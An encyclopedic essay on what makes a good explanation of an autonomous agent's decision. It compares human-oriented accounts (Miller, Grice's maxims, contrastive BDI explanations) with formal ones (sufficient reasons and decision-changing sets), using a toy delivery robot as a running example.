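# What makes a good explanation of an autonomous agent's decision: human-oriented and formal standards

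## Agents, decisions and why-questions

An explanation of an autonomous agent's decision answers the question of why the agent did what it did. An autonomous agent is a system that chooses its own actions, such as a delivery robot or a program that plays a video game. Some early AI programs could answer this question from their own code. MYCIN, an early-1970s research program for diagnosing bloodstream infections, could list the hand-written rules that had contributed to a diagnosis. Many agents now learn their behaviour from examples or trial and error instead, and have no such rules to list. Explainable AI is the field of research that tries to explain their decisions.

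Researchers disagree about what makes an answer good. Some judge it by its effect on the explainee, the person who receives the explanation. Tim Miller, for example, treats explanation as communication with a person. Others look for properties that a computer can check without involving a person, such as whether the facts in the explanation form a sufficient reason (a smallest set of facts that guarantees the decision whatever else is true), or whether the explanation has a defence against every argument that attacks it.

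### Learned policies

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from the consequences of its own actions. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) gives the standard definitions. A state is the situation the agent faces, described by a list of features. In each state the agent takes an action, arrives in a new state and receives a reward, a number that scores the immediate outcome. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible over time. Its policy, π, is the rule it uses to choose actions. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, π(s) = a, while a stochastic policy gives each action a probability in each state.

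Take a delivery robot whose state has three features: whether the battery is low, whether the parcel is urgent, and whether the delivery door is blocked. It has two actions, recharge and deliver, and this policy:

```
recharge if  battery low  and  (parcel not urgent  or  door blocked)
otherwise deliver
```

Three yes-or-no features give eight possible states, and the robot recharges in three of them. The rule is a toy example, so with a full battery the robot sets off towards the door even when it is blocked. The discussion below uses two of the eight states.

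| | Battery | Parcel | Delivery door | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | low | not urgent | blocked | recharge |
| State 2 | low | urgent | blocked | recharge |

Now suppose that nobody wrote this rule and that the robot acquired it by Q-learning, a common reinforcement-learning method. The robot keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward it can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. After every step it corrects the estimate:

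Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here r is the reward the robot has just received, s′ is the state it has reached, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, and the discount factor γ sets the weight of later rewards. After training, the robot picks the action with the higher estimate.

The finished robot therefore contains sixteen numbers, one for each pairing of a state with an action. In state 1, the number for recharging is larger than the number for delivering, and the robot contains no further reason for its choice. Past rewards shaped the numbers, but the numbers don't show which past events mattered, or whether the door or the parcel made the difference. For larger problems, engineers replace the table with a neural network, which doesn't even have a separate entry for each pairing.

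When someone asks why a robot recharged, the answer "because recharging had the higher value" is true but adds little to what the questioner already knew. In *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, Besold and Uckelman (2018) describe a bank customer who asks why the bank refused a loan and is told that the algorithm's output was "no". They accept this as a reason for the refusal but not as an explanation, and they compare it to a parent's "because I said so".

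### One decision, or the whole policy

The two-line rule above explains the robot's policy, but not yet why the robot recharged on a given afternoon. Saulières, who reviews more than 250 papers, separates methods that explain a whole policy from those that explain a particular sequence of events or a single action in a single state. A readable policy helps explain a single action, and Saulières treats that explanation as something one simply derives from the policy. But in state 1 every condition that the rule mentions in favour of recharging holds, so someone deriving the explanation must choose whether to cite all of them or only some. Much of the disagreement about good explanations is about how to make that choice.

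Explanations also differ in where they come from. An explanation is called intrinsic when the policy itself is built in a form people can read, such as a set of rules, a decision tree or an equation. A post hoc method explains a finished policy that was not designed to be read, for example by training a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the agent's choices, and showing it to the user. Among works that aim at a readable policy, Saulières counts 54 that learn one directly and 34 that fit a surrogate to an opaque policy.

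A post hoc surrogate may match the agent wherever somebody checked and differ elsewhere. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) conclude that designs claimed to be readable should face the same tests as post hoc methods, even though such designs seem to avoid this risk by having no second model. Their example, from language-processing software, is attention, a component of neural networks that assigns weights to the words of an input. Many researchers had regarded these weights as a built-in explanation of the network's output, until later work cast doubt on whether the weights reflect how the network reaches it.

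### Faithfulness and plausibility

Those tests must specify what they measure, and Jacovi and Goldberg insist on separating two properties that researchers often conflate. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the decision, while plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. They consider a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the program's real reasoning. In that case, a convincing but false explanation may be the worst possible outcome, worse than one the judge dismisses.

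An explanation can make sense to people without revealing how an agent decides, as research on the arcade game *Frogger* shows. For *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues had 60 people play the game, in which a frog has to cross a road and a river, and explain each move aloud. They collected more than 2,000 explained moves, then trained a neural network to translate a game state and a move into the sort of sentence a player would say. *Rationalization* (2017) had introduced the idea of explaining an agent's behaviour as if a human had performed it. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that the sentences are quick to generate and make sense to non-experts but need not reveal how the agent decides.

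The researchers built two versions. One generated its sentences from a seven-by-seven window of squares around the frog, because a Q-learning agent learns to play the game effectively with a limited window. The other used the whole board. When 65 people compared the results, 48 said the whole-board sentences gave them more confidence in the agent and 15 chose the windowed ones. The margins were similar when the researchers asked which style people would want from a companion robot that had made a mistake (46 to 17) or done something unexpected (45 to 18). Participants said the whole-board sentences showed foresight.

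An agent that plays from the window, though, never receives the far side of the river, so a sentence about logs there cannot describe what led to its decision. Listeners would still prefer that less faithful account by about three to one. The study supports this only indirectly, because participants watched moves by human players, who could see the whole board. The wider account may even have been closer to those players' reasons. Ehsan and colleagues also measured what people thought of the sentences, not whether the sentences were faithful. I think the safe conclusion is the narrower one that a listener's preference is weak evidence about what the decision-maker had in view.

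Usefulness doesn't make an explanation accurate either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the outputs with highlighted words and would do better at their task, even though every highlight would be wrong about what had driven the output.

Faithfulness is harder to define than these cases suggest. Jacovi and Goldberg find that many tests of it assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse this assumption themselves. Consider two robots that both follow the recharging rule in all eight states. After finding the battery low, one checks the door and looks at the parcel's label only if the door is clear. The other looks at the label first and checks the door only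 if the parcel is urgent. In state 1, the door-first robot never checks whether the parcel is urgent, so an explanation that mentions the parcel is accurate about the rule but inaccurate about what happened inside that robot. The assumption implies that both robots reason the same way, so a faithful method must explain them the same way. Anyone who thinks the order of the checks matters will reject the assumption and want an explanation of the computation as well as the rule it implements.

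Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful explanation of a large model a "unicorn". An explanation simplifies the model, so a critic can always find an input on which the two diverge. They propose measuring faithfulness by degree, and for particular tasks or regions of input.

### Explanation as deduction and explanation as an answer

The dispute over whether an explanation needs a listener is older than machine learning. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation and Other Essays in the Philosophy of Science* (1965), the philosopher Carl Hempel acknowledged that explaining something to a person means making that person understand it, and that what helps one person understand may not help another. He said the same of proof, since an argument may satisfy a beginner but fail to convince a mathematician. Yet mathematics also needs a concept of proof that does not depend on anyone's reaction, and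 Hempel wanted a similar concept of explanation.

His main proposal was the deductive-nomological model ("nomological" means roughly "lawful"). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, the model requires that the statement to be explained follow logically from the explaining statements, that these be true, and that they include at least one law of nature without which the deduction would fail. A robot's policy can play the same part as the law, though it is not a law of nature, because the recharge follows from the policy and the facts of the state.

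Hempel saw that such deductions need not be unique. Suppose someone heats a copper rod and stretches it at the same time, and it gets longer. We can validly deduce that it lengthened from the heat and a law about heated copper, or from the stress and a law about stressed copper. Hempel held that either deduction conclusively explains why the rod lengthened, and that the complaint that each leaves something out is groundless. Neither explains why it lengthened by a certain amount. He called events like this lengthening overdetermined. State 1, unlike State 2, has the same structure, since the parcel can wait and the door is also blocked.

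Hempel also discussed explanations of human action. The philosopher William Dray had argued that to explain an action is to show that it was the thing to do, given how the agent saw the situation. Hempel replied that this gives grounds for believing only that the action would have been rational, not that the agent performed it. The explanation also needs the premise that the agent was disposed to act rationally, because a good reason may have had no influence. Similarly, a robot with a low battery has a good reason to recharge, because it might otherwise strand a parcel halfway, but that reason may have played no part in producing the sixteen numbers.

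Critics found arguments that meet Hempel's conditions but explain nothing. One can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the height of the pole, the angle of the sun and the laws of optics, and this seems to explain the shadow's length. One can equally deduce the pole's height from the length of the shadow, but this does not seem to explain the height. Wesley Salmon's example is a man who regularly takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. No man who takes the pills becomes pregnant, so the deduction that he will not is sound. But the pills are irrelevant, and Hempel's conditions do not exclude irrelevant premises.

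Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, drew a more radical conclusion. An explanation, he argued, is an answer to a why-question, and the words of the question do not fix which question it is. The context has to supply three things:

- the topic, the fact that the questioner asks about;
- the contrast-class, the topic together with the alternatives to it that the questioner has in mind;
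- the relevance relation, the kind of reason wanted, such as a preceding cause, a motive or a function.

Someone who asks "Why did Adam eat the apple?" may want to know why he ate the apple rather than the pear, in which case the answer is that Eve offered him an apple. Or they may want to know his motive for eating it rather than refusing it. One can answer "Why does the blood circulate?" by saying that the heart pumps it or that the tissues need oxygen.

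Once the context has fixed the question, van Fraassen grades answers by how likely they are to be true, how strongly they favour the topic over its alternatives, and how they compare with other available answers. An answer favours the topic most strongly if, together with the relevant background knowledge, it implies the topic and rules out the alternatives. Hempel's deductive explanation is therefore the best case on this second criterion.

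Van Fraassen thought that context could reverse the direction of explanation in the flagpole case. In his example, a man builds a tower to a certain height so that its shadow will fall every evening on the terrace where he once declared his love, and so the shadow explains the tower's height. Philip Kitcher and Salmon answered that the man's desire for the shadow explains the height, and the shadow itself does not. They also objected, more broadly, that van Fraassen places no limits on the relevance relation. If "astral influence" can be a relevance relation, the positions of the planets can explain the time of a person's death. A defender can reply that current science rules that relation out, but then the distinction between good and bad explanations comes mostly from the science.

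Besold and Uckelman apply the context-dependent view of explanation to automated decisions. Someone asked why a car is red could mention the wavelengths it reflects, the person who painted it, the fact that nobody painted it blue, the owner's favourite colour, or a dealer who had only red cars left. All five can be reasons, but which of them explains the colour depends on who is asking and for what purpose. On their account, a reason becomes an explanation when it is relevant to the purpose of the question and enables the hearer to act in a more informed way. It need only approximate the truth, which allows more simplification than strict faithfulness does.

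Defenders of Hempel's view can accept much of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that interests plainly affect which fact a person wants explained, and that traditional theories can allow for this. Suppose somebody watches the robot recharge in state 1 and again in state 2, and each time asks why it recharged rather than delivered. The topic and the alternative are now fixed, but the two sides still disagree about whether the policy and the facts of the state alone determine the right answer, or whether it also depends on who asked.

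## Explanation as communication with a person

Two people who watch the delivery robot recharge may need different explanations, because they know and expected different things. On the human-oriented view, these differences help determine which explanation is right, as well as how to word it. Miller (2018) made an influential case for this view in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, after surveying more than 250 social science publications on explanation. He focused on everyday explanations of particular events rather than scientific explanations of general regularities.

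Miller complained that most researchers in explainable AI relied on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. In his view, their expertise in the systems makes them poor judges of what helps a layperson. He also thought that much of their work stopped at what he calls causal attribution, which is tracing the causes of a decision and displaying them. To explain the decision, somebody must also choose among the causes and convey the choice to a person, so that the person understands what happened.

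### Contrast and selection

Miller most stresses the finding that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, even when they mention only the first. He calls the alternative the foil, a term he takes from the philosopher Peter Lipton. It corresponds to the alternatives in van Fraassen's contrast-class. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since the heat was a reason for doing either. People mostly ask about events that surprise them, so the foil is usually what they had expected.

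Lipton proposed that a contrastive explanation, which answers "why P rather than Q?", must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. Suppose the robot recharges in state 2, with a low battery, an urgent parcel and a blocked door. One observer saw it deliver an urgent parcel yesterday, also on a low battery, when the door was clear, so for him the difference is the blocked door. Another saw it set off with an urgent parcel towards a blocked door, but on a full battery, so for her the difference is the battery. The state and the policy are the same for both observers, but neither answer would work for the other person, because it would cite a condition that also held in the case that person saw earlier.

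Defenders of Hempel can treat these as two different questions, but the agent still has to find out which one the person is asking. Lipton pointed out that reading a bare "why P?" as "why P rather than not-P?" doesn't help, because a full answer would have to list all the causes of P. Miller suggests asking the person for the foil where possible, and otherwise inferring it from what would have been normal, or from gestures and eye movements.

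Some philosophers deny that every why-question has a foil. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller cites, argue that people who ask out of curiosity may want an unbroken chain of causes, and that people typically ask contrastive questions when something surprises them.

A foil makes the explainer's work easier. Miller's running example is a program that classifies pictures of arthropods. An explainer can account for the label "beetle" rather than "spider" by mentioning only the six legs, without knowing how the program uses eyes, wings or stingers.

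Several causes may still remain, and people then select one or two. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky wrote a story of a few paragraphs about a Mr Jones who dies when a truck hits his car. The psychologist Denis Hilton later diagrammed the story and found more than 20 events and 30 causes, which is more than anyone would recite. Kahneman and Tversky asked readers to complete a sentence beginning "if only". Those who had read that Mr Jones took an unusual route home tended to change the route, while those who had read that he took his normal route but left early tended to change the time.

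People favour abnormal causes in other cases too. The 1986 explosion of the space shuttle *Challenger* needed both faulty seals and oxygen in the atmosphere, but only the seals seem to explain it, because oxygen is present at every launch. People also favour deliberate actions. In one experiment, participants judged ice on a road to be a better explanation of an accident when somebody had sprayed the road on purpose than when a storm had wetted it. Miller reports that people find a statistical generalisation unsatisfying unless it comes with a cause, so "the robot recharges in most states like this one" would be a weak answer.

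Lipton argued that people also prefer necessary causes. If a species of beetle grows long wings only at certain temperatures and only with either of two mutations, the temperature explains a beetle's long wings better than its particular mutation does, because the other mutation would have had the same effect. In state 1, the robot would not have recharged without the low battery, but it needed only one of its other two reasons, so by Lipton's criterion it should cite the battery. But if the battery runs low every afternoon and the door is rarely blocked, it should cite the door according to the preference for abnormal causes, so a designer needs another rule to choose between them.

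Miller describes the way people select what to include in an explanation as biased, and evidence about how people explain things doesn't by itself show how a machine should. He argues for imitating people because they will bring the same expectations to a machine, and because complete explanations demand too much of them. This is a good argument for leaving things out, but a weaker one for leaving out whatever a human explainer would, since an engineer looking for a fault may need to know about the oxygen rather than the seals.

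### The rules of conversation

Miller's third main theme is that explanation is social. An explainer chooses what to say based on what they think the other person believes, and the other person can ask follow-up questions. Someone told that a program labeled a picture "spider" because the animal has eight legs may ask how the program counted them, or why it didn't answer "octopus". A good explainer keeps track of what they have already told the person.

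An explanation given in a conversation should follow the rules of conversation. The philosopher Paul Grice set out four of these rules, which he called maxims, in 1975. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) adopts them as requirements for a program that explains its decisions. The last column below applies them to the robot in state 2, for a listener who yesterday saw it deliver an urgent parcel through a clear door on a low battery.

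| Maxim | What the speaker should do | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Give answers that are true, as far as the speaker knows | Cite only conditions that held and that affected the choice |
| Quantity | Give as much information as the listener needs, and no more | Mention the blocked door without listing every sensor reading |
| Relation | Keep to what is relevant | Leave out the battery, which was just as low yesterday |
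| Manner | Be clear, orderly and brief | Say "the door is blocked" rather than "feature 3 equals 1" |

Three of Grice's maxims depend on the listener, while the maxim of quality depends on the speaker's knowledge. A person who sincerely gives a mistaken reason for an action has not broken the maxim of quality. The same standard is too lenient for an agent, because its explanations may come from a separate program that has a wrong account of the agent's policy. The robot's entry for quality is therefore stricter than Grice's wording.

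Miller is more lenient still, saying that when the aim is to win someone's trust, persuading them may matter more than conveying the true cause. A less likely but more convincing explanation could then be better if it leads them to act positively. That would allow the convincing but false explanation that Jacovi and Goldberg considered the worst outcome for a judge. Defenders of the human-oriented view can avoid this concession by requiring that everything the agent cites be true of the decision, and letting the listener's needs determine which of the true things it cites.

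### From a tree of goals to an answer

An agent can follow this advice only if it has something suitable to cite. The psychologist Bertram Malle found that people explain deliberate actions by giving reasons, which are desires, beliefs and valuings. A valuing is a positive or negative attitude towards an action or its outcome. Some agents have similar items in their programs. For a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, a programmer writes goals, plans for achieving them and the conditions under which each plan is available, and the agent chooses among the available plans as it runs.

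Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, describes an algorithm that turns such a program into answers. It starts from a tree with the main goal at the top and actions at the ends of the branches. His example is an agent that wants coffee:

```
get coffee (choose one)
  kitchen coffee (in order)       if a staff card is available
    get a staff card (choose one)
      get own card                if the agent has its own card
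      get a colleague's card      if a colleague's card is available
    go to the kitchen
    get the coffee
  office coffee (in order)        if Ann is in her office
    go to the office
    get a pod
    get the coffee
  shop coffee (in order)          if the agent has money
    go to the shop
    pay
    get the coffee
```

Suppose Ann is out, the agent has money, and both its own card and a colleague's are available. The agent fetches its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. Someone then asks, "Why did you get your own card?" The algorithm builds the answer in four steps.

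1. It climbs from the action to the top of the tree and collects the goals on the way as desires. It skips the "choose one" goals, because "I wanted kitchen coffee" is more informative than "I wanted coffee".
2. It collects the beliefs that made the action possible. These are the conditions attached to the action and to the goals above it, together with whatever the action and the steps before it required. It leaves out any requirement that an earlier step of the plan had itself brought about, such as being at the shop after walking there.
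3. At each "choose one" goal on the way up, it looks for options whose conditions failed, and adds those failures as beliefs.
4. At the same goals, it looks for options that were available but that the agent did not take. For each one it adds a valuing, which states that the agent preferred the option it took.

Programmers can also fix the order in which an agent considers its options, in which case the algorithm includes only the failed conditions of options before the chosen one. If the options exclude each other, it includes no failed conditions, since the condition of the chosen option already implies that the others failed. It adds no valuings in either case.

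For the coffee agent, the result is six factors. Changing the question to "Why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?" reduces them to two.

| Factor | Where it comes from | Kept with the foil "a colleague's card"? |
|---|---|---|
| Desire: kitchen coffee | The goal above the action | No |
| Belief: the agent has its own card | The action's own condition | Yes |
| Belief: a staff card is available | The condition on the kitchen plan | No |
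| Belief: Ann is not in her office | The failed condition on the office plan | No |
| Valuing: own card over a colleague's | The choice between cards | Yes |
| Valuing: kitchen coffee over shop coffee | The choice between kinds of coffee | No |

The shorter answer comes from a filter. The algorithm finds the lowest goal shared by the action and the foil, here getting a staff card. It keeps the reasons for the choice made at that goal and discards the desires, conditions and choices from shared goals higher up. Either card would have served the plan to get kitchen coffee, so the plan cannot explain the choice of card. The filter also removes the requirements of earlier actions. Winikoff justifies this with Grice's maxims, because a person who asks about one action implies that the earlier ones were as expected.

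Whether naming a foil shortens the explanation depends on the foil. If the question is "Why did you get your own card instead of going to the shop?", the two actions share only the goal at the top of the tree, so Winikoff's definitions return all six factors. One of these is that Ann was out, which is irrelevant by Lipton's condition because it does not favour the kitchen over the shop. When the questioner mentions no foil, the algorithm combines the answers for every possible foil, which again gives six factors for the coffee agent, consistent with Lipton's warning about "rather than not-P".

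Winikoff used 1,000 random trees to measure how much shorter contrastive answers usually are than full ones. Each tree had at least 20 nodes (goals and actions), no more than five levels, and up to five branches below each goal. He took these sizes from an earlier researcher's tree for a pancake-making agent. For every action and every possible foil, he compared the number of factors in the two answers. Once full answers had more than about ten factors, the median contrastive answer stopped growing, so longer explanations were shortened more. Trees for a lift controller and a logistics program, taken from a competition for such agents, also yielded much shorter answers. Because the contrastive filter can only remove factors, the test measures how much shorter the answers are and doesn't show that they are better. People in Winikoff's later experiment did not consistently prefer the contrastive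 answers.

The coffee example has a further problem. The algorithm infers that the agent "prefers" its own card from the fact that the agent took that card when another was available, so the answer would be the same if the agent had picked a card at random. One of the two remaining factors therefore adds little more than "because recharging had the higher value" did for the robot. Winikoff notes that a designer can make these answers more precise by adding information about values to the tree.

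An earlier survey suggests that this addition is worth making. In *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* (Winikoff and Sidorenko, 2023), participants imagined that a phone assistant had unexpectedly bought them a bus ticket home, then ranked five explanations. The valuing in these explanations gave a specific reason: the bus was the quickest way home, and the assistant believed that speed mattered most to the user. Including it multiplied the odds that participants would prefer an explanation by about eleven. Including beliefs roughly doubled the odds, and including desires raised them by 72 percent. The favourite explanation combined beliefs with the valuing, and participants preferred it to the shorter ones that contained only one of the two. Winikoff and Sidorenko conclude that single-factor explanations, which some earlier systems gave, are too short, but they tested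 only one scenario.

### Finding a reason by imagining the alternative

The nurse-scheduling agent of Merhout and Inclezan finds reasons for its decisions by working out what would have happened otherwise. It assigns hospital nurses to shifts under twenty requirements, or norms, which its designers call policies (not in the reinforcement-learning sense). One norm forbids understaffing, one requires each nurse's weekly days off to be consecutive, and eighteen record individual nurses' preferences. The agent may break norms, but each violation adds penalty points, and it looks for the schedule with the lowest total. An understaffed shift adds five points plus the number of missing nurses, so a shift that needs three nurses but has only one adds seven. Breaking any other norm adds three.

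A user picks a question from a template, such as why Zelda had 3 February 2024 off. The program adds a constraint that forbids giving her that day off and solves the scheduling problem again. The new schedule incurs a three-point penalty because Zelda wants her first weekly day off to be a Saturday, and 3 February was a Saturday. The program translates this penalty into an English message for the user, which explains that the schedule would have violated Zelda's preference without this day off.

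This is a contrastive explanation in Miller's sense, with the foil as an input. It also has content that the coffee agent's bare preferences lack, because each penalty has a name a person can understand. The Q-learning robot has no such names. One could force it to deliver in state 2 and watch it arrive at a blocked door with a low battery, but that outcome would explain its decision only if similar outcomes during training had lowered the value it assigned to delivering.

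A second example shows how an explanation can sound more conclusive than it is. The user asks why Howard did not have the day shift on 8 February. Howard has no preferences, so the program has to search through everyone else's to see whether he would fit. The search did not finish, so Merhout and Inclezan stop it after five seconds and use the latest schedule it has found. In that schedule, Yanni works a night shift although she prefers days. The program reports that if Howard had worked the day shift, "all possible schedules would violate policies", and gives Yanni's preference as the reason. A note adds that other schedules might violate other policies.

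But an unfinished search cannot rule out a schedule that gives Howard the day shift and satisfies everyone. The explanation follows the maxims of relation and manner but violates the maxim of quality, because it goes beyond what the program has worked out.

Merhout and Inclezan showed both explanations to 12 people. For each one, nine people said it made sense at once, and only one person said the explanation about Zelda made no sense. Eight thought the Zelda explanation contained the right amount of information. Seven thought the same of the explanation about Howard, while five wanted more, and one asked for all the reasons instead of the note. The difference may be due to chance, since so few people took part. The survey also asked only whether people understood the explanations, so it could not have shown that one of them was unsupported.

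### Explaining by purpose

Programmers give BDI agents their goals, but a study of driving suggests that people like explanations in terms of goals whether or not they know an agent was designed to have them. For *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2025), Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues created 14 short animations of traffic seen from above, each with one blue car. In one, the car slows at a corner where a building blocks the view, turns right and stops for pedestrians. Each of the 54 participants watched seven animations. Half of them read that the blue car was self-driving, and the other half read only that it was a car.

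For each animation, the participants responded to four requests:

- describe the car's actions;
- explain why it took these actions "over different actions to reach its goal";
- explain how the situation influenced it;
- describe changes to the situation that would make it act differently.

The second request was for an explanation by purpose, the third for what the researchers call a mechanistic explanation, and the fourth for a counterfactual one. One person wrote that the car at the corner acted to obey the law and keep the pedestrians safe. Another wrote that the car could have sped up at once if the pedestrians hadn't been there.

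A separate group of 382 people rated 986 of these explanations, excluding the plain descriptions. Gyevnar and colleagues averaged the ratings for satisfaction, completeness and detail into one quality score. Explanations written in response to the purpose request scored higher than counterfactual ones by an estimated 0.09, and mechanistic ones by an estimated 0.10. These differences are small and don't favour purpose over mechanism. The raters' own judgements provide stronger evidence for purpose. Whichever request had prompted an explanation, people rated it higher if they thought it referred to the car's goals, desires or intentions. This perceived purpose was the best single predictor of both quality and trust among the features the researchers measured. Telling the writers that the car drove itself had no detectable effect on the ratings or on how much purpose the raters saw.

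People also used the language of purpose without prompting. Phrases such as "in order to" or "waited to" appeared in 38 percent of the plain descriptions.

This result is compatible with Miller's account of contrastive explanation, and perhaps mildly supports it. Miller's contrast is between actions, such as stopping rather than driving on. When instructing participants, Gyevnar and colleagues used the word "contrastive" for the counterfactual kind of explanation, but their counterfactual request concerned changes to the situation. The phrase "different actions" appeared in the purpose request.

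Earlier experiments had favoured counterfactual explanations. In one that Gyevnar and colleagues cite, people learned why a program had judged a driver to be over the alcohol limit. They were more satisfied when told that three units would have kept the driver below the limit than when told that five units had put the driver over it. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that people treat a simple calculation as a mechanism but a car in traffic as an agent. Their study didn't compare simple and complex systems directly, so this remains a plausible conjecture.

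### When the agent has no beliefs to report

The preference for purposes leads to the main objection to this approach. In a BDI agent, the goals and conditions that an explanation mentions are parts of the program that chose the action. The Q-learning robot might tell someone that it wanted to deliver the parcel safely and believed the door was blocked, but no entry in its table corresponds to that desire. Such an explanation may be a fiction, like the *Frogger* sentences about parts of the board that the agent could not take into account.

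People's acceptance of such accounts does not show that the accounts are correct. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of two moving triangles and a circle, and the viewers described the shapes as having intentions, emotions and personalities. Miller takes this as evidence that people will expect machines to explain themselves in the terms people use with each other. It is equally good evidence that people will see purposes where there are none. The driving study also could not test whether explanations were correct, because the researchers had animated the cars themselves and there was no learned policy to describe.

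Defenders of the approach can reply that beliefs and desires are useful because they predict what an agent will do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of treating a system the intentional stance. Miller points out that even in people, beliefs and desires may not be what truly causes behaviour, though people use them to model and predict one another. Their advantage is that they still apply when circumstances change. If somebody builds a wall between Romeo and Juliet, Romeo will climb it or knock it down, whereas iron filings drawn to a magnet will stop at the wall. An observer who knows what Romeo wants can predict that he will find a way past an obstacle new to them both. Similarly, Gyevnar and colleagues argue that a driver's wish to get home predicts where the driver will end up even when the usual road is closed.

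According to this reply, it can be correct to ascribe a desire to an agent that doesn't store one. Winikoff suggests extending his method to other kinds of agents by modelling their observed behaviour and ascribing beliefs and intentions based on that model. Miller similarly proposes that an agent keep a separate, more abstract model of its own decisions just for explaining them, even if the model only approximates how it decides.

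The reply fails when the predictions are wrong in cases that matter to the listener. Suppose an observer concludes that the delivery robot wants to deliver parcels, puts urgent ones first, tries not to run out of power, and won't travel to a door it believes is blocked. This explanation fits the three states in which the robot recharges and the three in which it delivers to a clear door. In the other two states, the battery is full and the door is blocked. The observer expects the robot to wait, but it sets off. Someone who trusted the explanation would leave the robot unattended when it needed help.

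The observer could rescue the account by adding that a robot with a full battery believes the door will open before it arrives. Enough additions like this can make beliefs and desires fit any behaviour, but then they no longer predict anything. To count as evidence, an ascription must come before the behaviour that tests it. The test must also include situations unlike those that suggested the ascription, because a wrong account can easily fit familiar ones.

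An account that predicts a robot's behavior perfectly may still not answer the question a person is asking. The same beliefs and desires predict the door-first robot and the label-first robot equally well. That is enough for a warehouse worker who wants to know what the robot will do next, but not for an engineer who wants to know whether a misread label affected the decision. Miller assumes that an agent explaining its own decision is certain of the causes. This is reasonable for a program with an explicit tree of goals, but with a learned policy, someone has to find the causes before explaining the decision.

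## Explanation as a logical guarantee

One way to find out what a learned decision depends on is to look for facts that guarantee it. Suppose the delivery robot recharges in state 1, with a low battery, a parcel that can wait and a blocked door. A technician learns that it recharged because the battery was low, concludes that it will stay on its charger while the battery is low, and starts to repair a wheel. Then an urgent parcel comes in, somebody clears the door, and the robot drives off, as its policy requires. The explanation was true, and the robot would not have recharged without the low battery, but a low battery alone does not guarantee that it recharges.

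Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, argues that an explanation which fits more than one decision is useless in practice. He gives the example of an explanation that applied equally to a declined loan application and an approved one. Most popular post hoc methods, including SHAP, which gives each feature an importance score, cannot rule this out. He thinks such explanations could have catastrophic consequences where errors can kill or seriously harm people. His argument is strongest when somebody will apply the explanation to new cases, as the technician did. A person who only wants to know about one afternoon loses less if the explanation doesn't apply to the next.

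### Sufficient reasons and decision-changing sets

Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, defines two kinds of set for a model that assigns an output to every input. A deterministic policy π is such a model, so the definitions carry over to an agent in a state s. A set X of features is sufficient if the agent takes the same action in every state that matches s on those features:

for every state x: if x agrees with s on X, then π(x) = π(s)

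A sufficient reason, also called an abductive explanation (AXp), is a sufficient set of features that stops being sufficient if any one of them is removed.

The other definition concerns change. A set Y can change the decision if altering only the features in Y can lead to a different action:

for some state x: x agrees with s outside Y, and π(x) ≠ π(s)

A decision-changing set is a set of features whose values can be changed to alter the decision while all other features stay fixed, with no superfluous features in the set. Researchers call it a contrastive explanation (CXp), although it does not specify a foil.

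Both definitions call a set smallest when no member can be removed without losing the guarantee, even if another set has fewer members. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023), in *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, show that such a set need not be the shortest, using a toy network with three inputs. The first two inputs together guarantee a certain output, and so does the third alone. Both sets are sufficient reasons, but the one containing only the third input is the shortest.

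The robot's two states give these sets:

| | Sufficient reasons | Decision-changing sets |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 (low, not urgent, blocked) | low and not urgent; low and blocked | battery; parcel together with door |
| State 2 (low, urgent, blocked) | low and blocked | battery; door |

In state 1, a low battery and a parcel that can wait guarantee that the robot recharges, whether or not the door is blocked. A low battery and a blocked door also guarantee it, whether or not the parcel is urgent. Charging the battery would make the robot deliver instead. So would making the parcel urgent and clearing the door, but doing only one of these would leave the robot with its other reason to recharge.

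State 2 has one sufficient reason but two decision-changing sets. These sets match the two answers, door and battery, that different observers needed earlier. The definition yields both features, and the foil determines which one to cite.

### Finding a sufficient reason

A simple algorithm finds one sufficient reason. It starts with all the facts about the state and tries to delete them one at a time. Each time, it searches for a state that agrees with the remaining facts but leads to another action. If it finds one, it puts the fact back, and otherwise it leaves the fact out for good. In state 1, it might proceed as follows:

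| Fact to delete | Facts still fixed | Could the robot deliver? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery low | Not urgent, blocked | Yes, with a full battery | Keep |
| Parcel not urgent | Low, blocked | No | Delete |
| Door blocked | Low | Yes, with an urgent parcel and a clear door | Keep |

The result is "low and blocked". If the algorithm tries the door before the parcel, it deletes the door, then has to keep the parcel, and returns "low and not urgent". The order in which the algorithm tries the facts therefore determines which of the two correct reasons a user receives. A single pass is always enough, because a fact that is needed when many others are held fixed is still needed when fewer are.

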